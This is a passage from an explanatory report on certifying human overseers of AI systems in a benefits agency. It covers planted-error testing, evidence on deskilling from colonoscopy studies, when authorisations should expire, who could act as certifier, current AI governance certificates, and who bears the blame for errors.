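She might ask for permission to work alone on files without handwriting, where she caught 33 of 34 errors. The committee should refuse this too. Someone who catches only 90% of errors would do at least that well 13% of the time, and the committee chose this group of files after seeing the results, which makes her performance on them look better than it is.

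Under the staged scheme, failing the test would return her to stage 2. Doing this for all her files would be too harsh, because a test this short also fails most good caseworkers. It would be fairer to have a senior countersign her files that contain handwritten evidence and keep her at stage 3 for the rest, with a sample checked afterwards. She can then take the fairer 180-error test. The committee gives her its reasons in writing, including the five file numbers, and has four more assessors watch her in the meantime.

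### Whether skill fades when people rely on AI

A caseworker may lose the skill that earned her authorisation. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations, and from then on it was used on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

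Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience was not the cause.

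Other causes are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have helped to show which explanation was right. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if the earlier results had been partly luck.

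In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with the AI switched on, a lower rate than without it in the first period. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that something besides reliance on AI had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only half convincing, because one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did stay the same. In a reply printed with letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025),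 the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

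| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (range 0.53 to 0.89), so the two ranges overlap. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so their group's result is less certain.

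The studies also differed in when researchers measured doctors' unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to the benefits agency, whose caseworkers use the system every day. A third study, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring, found that unaided detection held up over three years, although doctors may improve over that time anyway.

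People may also try less hard. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with an AI assistant at first. After the researchers removed the assistant, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more. People are unlikely to lose reading skills in a single session, so the result probably reflects effort or expectations.

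It is plausible that people's unaided performance drops while they use AI, but nobody has established how much or how quickly, so an agency cannot use this evidence to choose between retesting after six months and after 18. The possibility does justify a precaution that takes little time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Deciding three claims a month without an AI recommendation would take the caseworker 12 minutes a month and give the agency 36 unaided decisions a year to compare with her earlier ones.

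### When an authorisation should expire

Two older occupations have detailed rules for keeping permission to do supervisory work. In the EU, Regulation 2015/340 ties an air traffic controller's licence to particular sectors or working positions through a "unit endorsement", which lasts at most three years. The controller must work a minimum number of hours, may not go more than 90 days without using the endorsement, and must pass a new competence assessment to renew it.

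American nuclear reactor operators face stricter rules under Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations. Their licence has long lasted six years and covered a particular plant, and it ends when they leave the company. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before working independently again.

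At the benefits office, the minimum of 56 hours a quarter would mean eight seven-hour days, or 840 files at four minutes each. The 40 supervised hours would mean countersigning 600 files. These numbers come from a very different job, but the agency can use them as a starting point for a pilot. The table combines them with the expiry dates already in the caseworker's activity description.

| Event | Consequence | How she regains her stage |
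|---|---|---|
| 12 months since her last full planted-error test | Her authorisation lapses on a date she knows in advance | She passes a new test, which she can take before that date |
| Fewer than 840 files in a quarter | A senior checks a sample of her decisions | She completes a quarter above the minimum, with sound decisions |
| Three months without this work | A senior countersigns every decision | 600 countersigned files and a short planted-error test |
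| A significant new version of the system, or new input forms | She drops one stage | She passes a test on the new errors |
| A new case type | She starts at stage 2 for that type only | She advances through the usual stages |
| A serious incident, or several similar errors | A senior countersigns the affected case types from the same day | The committee reviews the case within ten working days |

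The agency could spread the annual test across normal work. Planting one file each working day would provide 180 results well within a year. The agency should judge the results on a fixed date. If it checked the running total every week and acted on the first run of poor results, it would eventually demote good caseworkers by chance.

The response to an incident should be both quick and fair. Air traffic control has a useful procedure for this, called provisional inability. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and tell their employer, and the employer can also declare the inability. Either way, the controller stops work before anyone has decided whether she did anything wrong. In the benefits office, countersigning could begin the same afternoon, with no loss of pay for the overseer, while the committee finds out whether she overlooked a letter or the system failed to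 display it.

Permanent withdrawal needs more care because she could lose her job. She should see the evidence, have time to answer it, and be able to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. If the agency withdraws her authorisation, it must also review the claims she has decided since she last passed the test, starting with the kinds she got wrong. The rules for the American smear test impose a similar duty on laboratories after a second failure.

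### Who could certify overseers

The agency can authorise its own caseworkers, but someone else might be better placed to certify them. Each possible certifier has an obvious strength and either a conflict of interest or a shortcoming that is just as obvious.

| Certifier | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the agency) | Knows the claims and working conditions, and can act the same day | Needs enough caseworkers to pass |
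| Provider (the system's developer) | Knows the system's faults best | Gains if its customers' overseers look competent |
| Professional body | Knows the occupation and can write a credible standard | May protect its members, and AI overseers have no established profession |
| Independent certification body | Has no stake in the result, and its certificate can move with the person | Cannot easily test people on every system and version |
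| State | Can make the requirement binding and forbid unqualified work | Slow to update tests, and in this example it also runs the agency |

The ISO/IEC 17024 standard deals with several of these conflicts. Its 2012 edition requires a certification body to base its scheme on an analysis of the job and to run fair, valid and reliable examinations. It bars anyone who trained or examined a candidate from deciding on that candidate's certificate. The body must have procedures for renewal, suspension, withdrawal and appeals, and must treat the sale of training by the same organisation as a threat to its impartiality. But the standard doesn't set the content of the scheme, so a body could follow all these rules and still certify overseers with a multiple-choice test.

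Germany's rules for driverless vehicles rely mainly on credentials. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The 2022 ordinance on autonomous driving, as adopted, required this person to be a qualified engineer or state-certified technician in a relevant field and to hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The manufacturer must offer training. The credentials are easy to check, but an engineering degree is weak evidence that someone will reject a dangerous manoeuvre.

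In air traffic control and nuclear power, a public authority and the employer divide the work. The authority licenses air traffic controllers and approves the competence scheme that each employer writes for its own unit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator, while the power company runs the continuing training. In both cases, the authorisation covers a particular workplace.

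A similar division would suit the benefits agency. An independent body could certify the skills a caseworker takes from job to job, such as reading medical evidence, applying disability law and finding errors in a standard set of files. The agency would then authorise her for its own system after testing her on planted errors from that system. The provider would supply examples of known faults but have no say in who passes. A professional body could write the task description, and a regulator separate from the agency would approve the scheme and inspect the results. Individual state licences, as in nuclear power, would be hard to justify for thousands of caseworkers unless this lighter arrangement failed.

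### What today's AI certificates test

No widely used AI governance certificate appears to test whether someone can catch a wrong output. The best known is the AI Governance Professional certificate from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its 2025 examination had 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as AI law, risk and the governance of AI development and use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched an AI auditing certificate that year with 90 multiple-choice questions, open to people who already held a recognised audit qualification. PECB, a training and certification company, certifies people to audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, based on a written examination and professional experience.

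These certificates may be good evidence of the knowledge they cover, and one could well help someone who writes the benefits agency's oversight policy. But none of the three examinations gives candidates a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and counts how many of the wrong ones they stop. Renewal can be even less connected to performance, because certificate holders can earn continuing education credit by reading. For example, the IAPP gives credit for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article in which Andrews reports a researcher's warning that training decision-makers is not foolproof.

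To find out whether a certificate tests performance, an employer can ask the issuer how many wrong outputs each candidate faces, how many correct ones are mixed in, and what share of each a candidate can misjudge and still pass. If the issuer has no answer, the certificate covers only knowledge.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators face the same choice when they inspect the agency. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist based on Article 14 to check that the overseer has had suitable training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. At the other, researchers observe overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

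A checklist is quick and cheap, but an organisation can satisfy it with oversight that doesn't work. Empirical testing measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run the tests. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. For some requirements, such as fairness, there is no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

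Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. An agency whose caseworkers have all attended the course and signed the form would never trigger the test. It makes more sense to choose the method by the type of question. An inspector can see whether the stop button works, whether caseworkers can open every document, and whether they can override without a manager's signature. She has to test every time whether they catch errors. Testing is expensive for a first study, as Langer and colleagues worry, but much less so for an agency that already plants errors, since the inspector can examine its results and add some test files of her own.

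*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues more sharply against checklists. Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. Outsiders can see only procedure, such as who was assigned and who attended the training, and this is a poor proxy for that ability. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that an organisation can prove its oversight works only by promising to pay if it fails, because a company with weak overseers could not afford to make the same promise.

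The promised payment has to be large because many failures never come to light. In Bauer's model, if *v* is the loss from a failure and θ is the chance that someone can establish it, the payment must be at least *v* ÷ θ. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant €6,000 and only one in four comes to light, the payment would have to be at least €24,000. Courts in many countries are reluctant to enforce payments so far above the actual loss. English courts may enforce them to protect a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as such an interest.

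He is right about procedure, but payment is not the only proof. A regulator can plant errors to test directly whether an overseer can find and override a wrong output, without waiting for anyone to suffer a loss. A promise to pay would still be useful, because it gives the organisation a reason to keep its oversight working between inspections. It would do least for claimants who never find out that they were wrongly refused.

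### Who takes the blame

Certification could make things worse for the caseworker. When a wrong refusal leaves someone without money, the agency could use her certificate to show that it had appointed a competent person, and blame her for the mistake. Andrews expects that when a system causes harm, it will matter how closely people followed the oversight instructions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools to carry it.

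Fear of blame can also damage oversight. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, describes an expert who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the system may feel safer. A caseworker who thinks this way could pass every test, because nobody will blame her for an override there, and still accept doubtful refusals at work.

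The reply to the objection is to certify the job along with the person. Her authorisation would state the conditions under which she passed: four minutes a file, access to all documents, power to override without a signature, and a senior colleague available for difficult cases. It would lapse if the agency changed those conditions. If a backlog led her manager to assign 150 files a day instead of 105, she would have 2.8 minutes for each, and nobody would have tested her at that speed. The agency would have to reduce the load or test her again, with no mark on her record.

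The document should also state how many errors she is likely to miss, such as two in every 1,000 files at a 90% catch rate. These misses are a foreseeable result of the standard the agency chose, so she should not face discipline for them unless she was careless, for example by never opening the evidence. The agency has to budget for finding and correcting them.

Her certificate would not relieve the agency of its legal duties, since Article 26 requires the deployer to provide competent overseers and give them authority and support. Claimants may still find it hard to get compensation. As Bauer notes, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. But it covers injuries, damaged property and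 lost data, so it would not normally help someone who only lost benefit payments. That person mostly depends on appeals and on the agency's willingness to reopen old decisions.

When conditions are certified, the agency that controls them could describe them too favourably. An outside inspector can compare the stated four minutes with the system's logs and ask caseworkers privately what happens when they override. If the logs show 150 files a day, the inspector should suspend the agency's permission to use the system for those claims before anyone questions the caseworker's competence.
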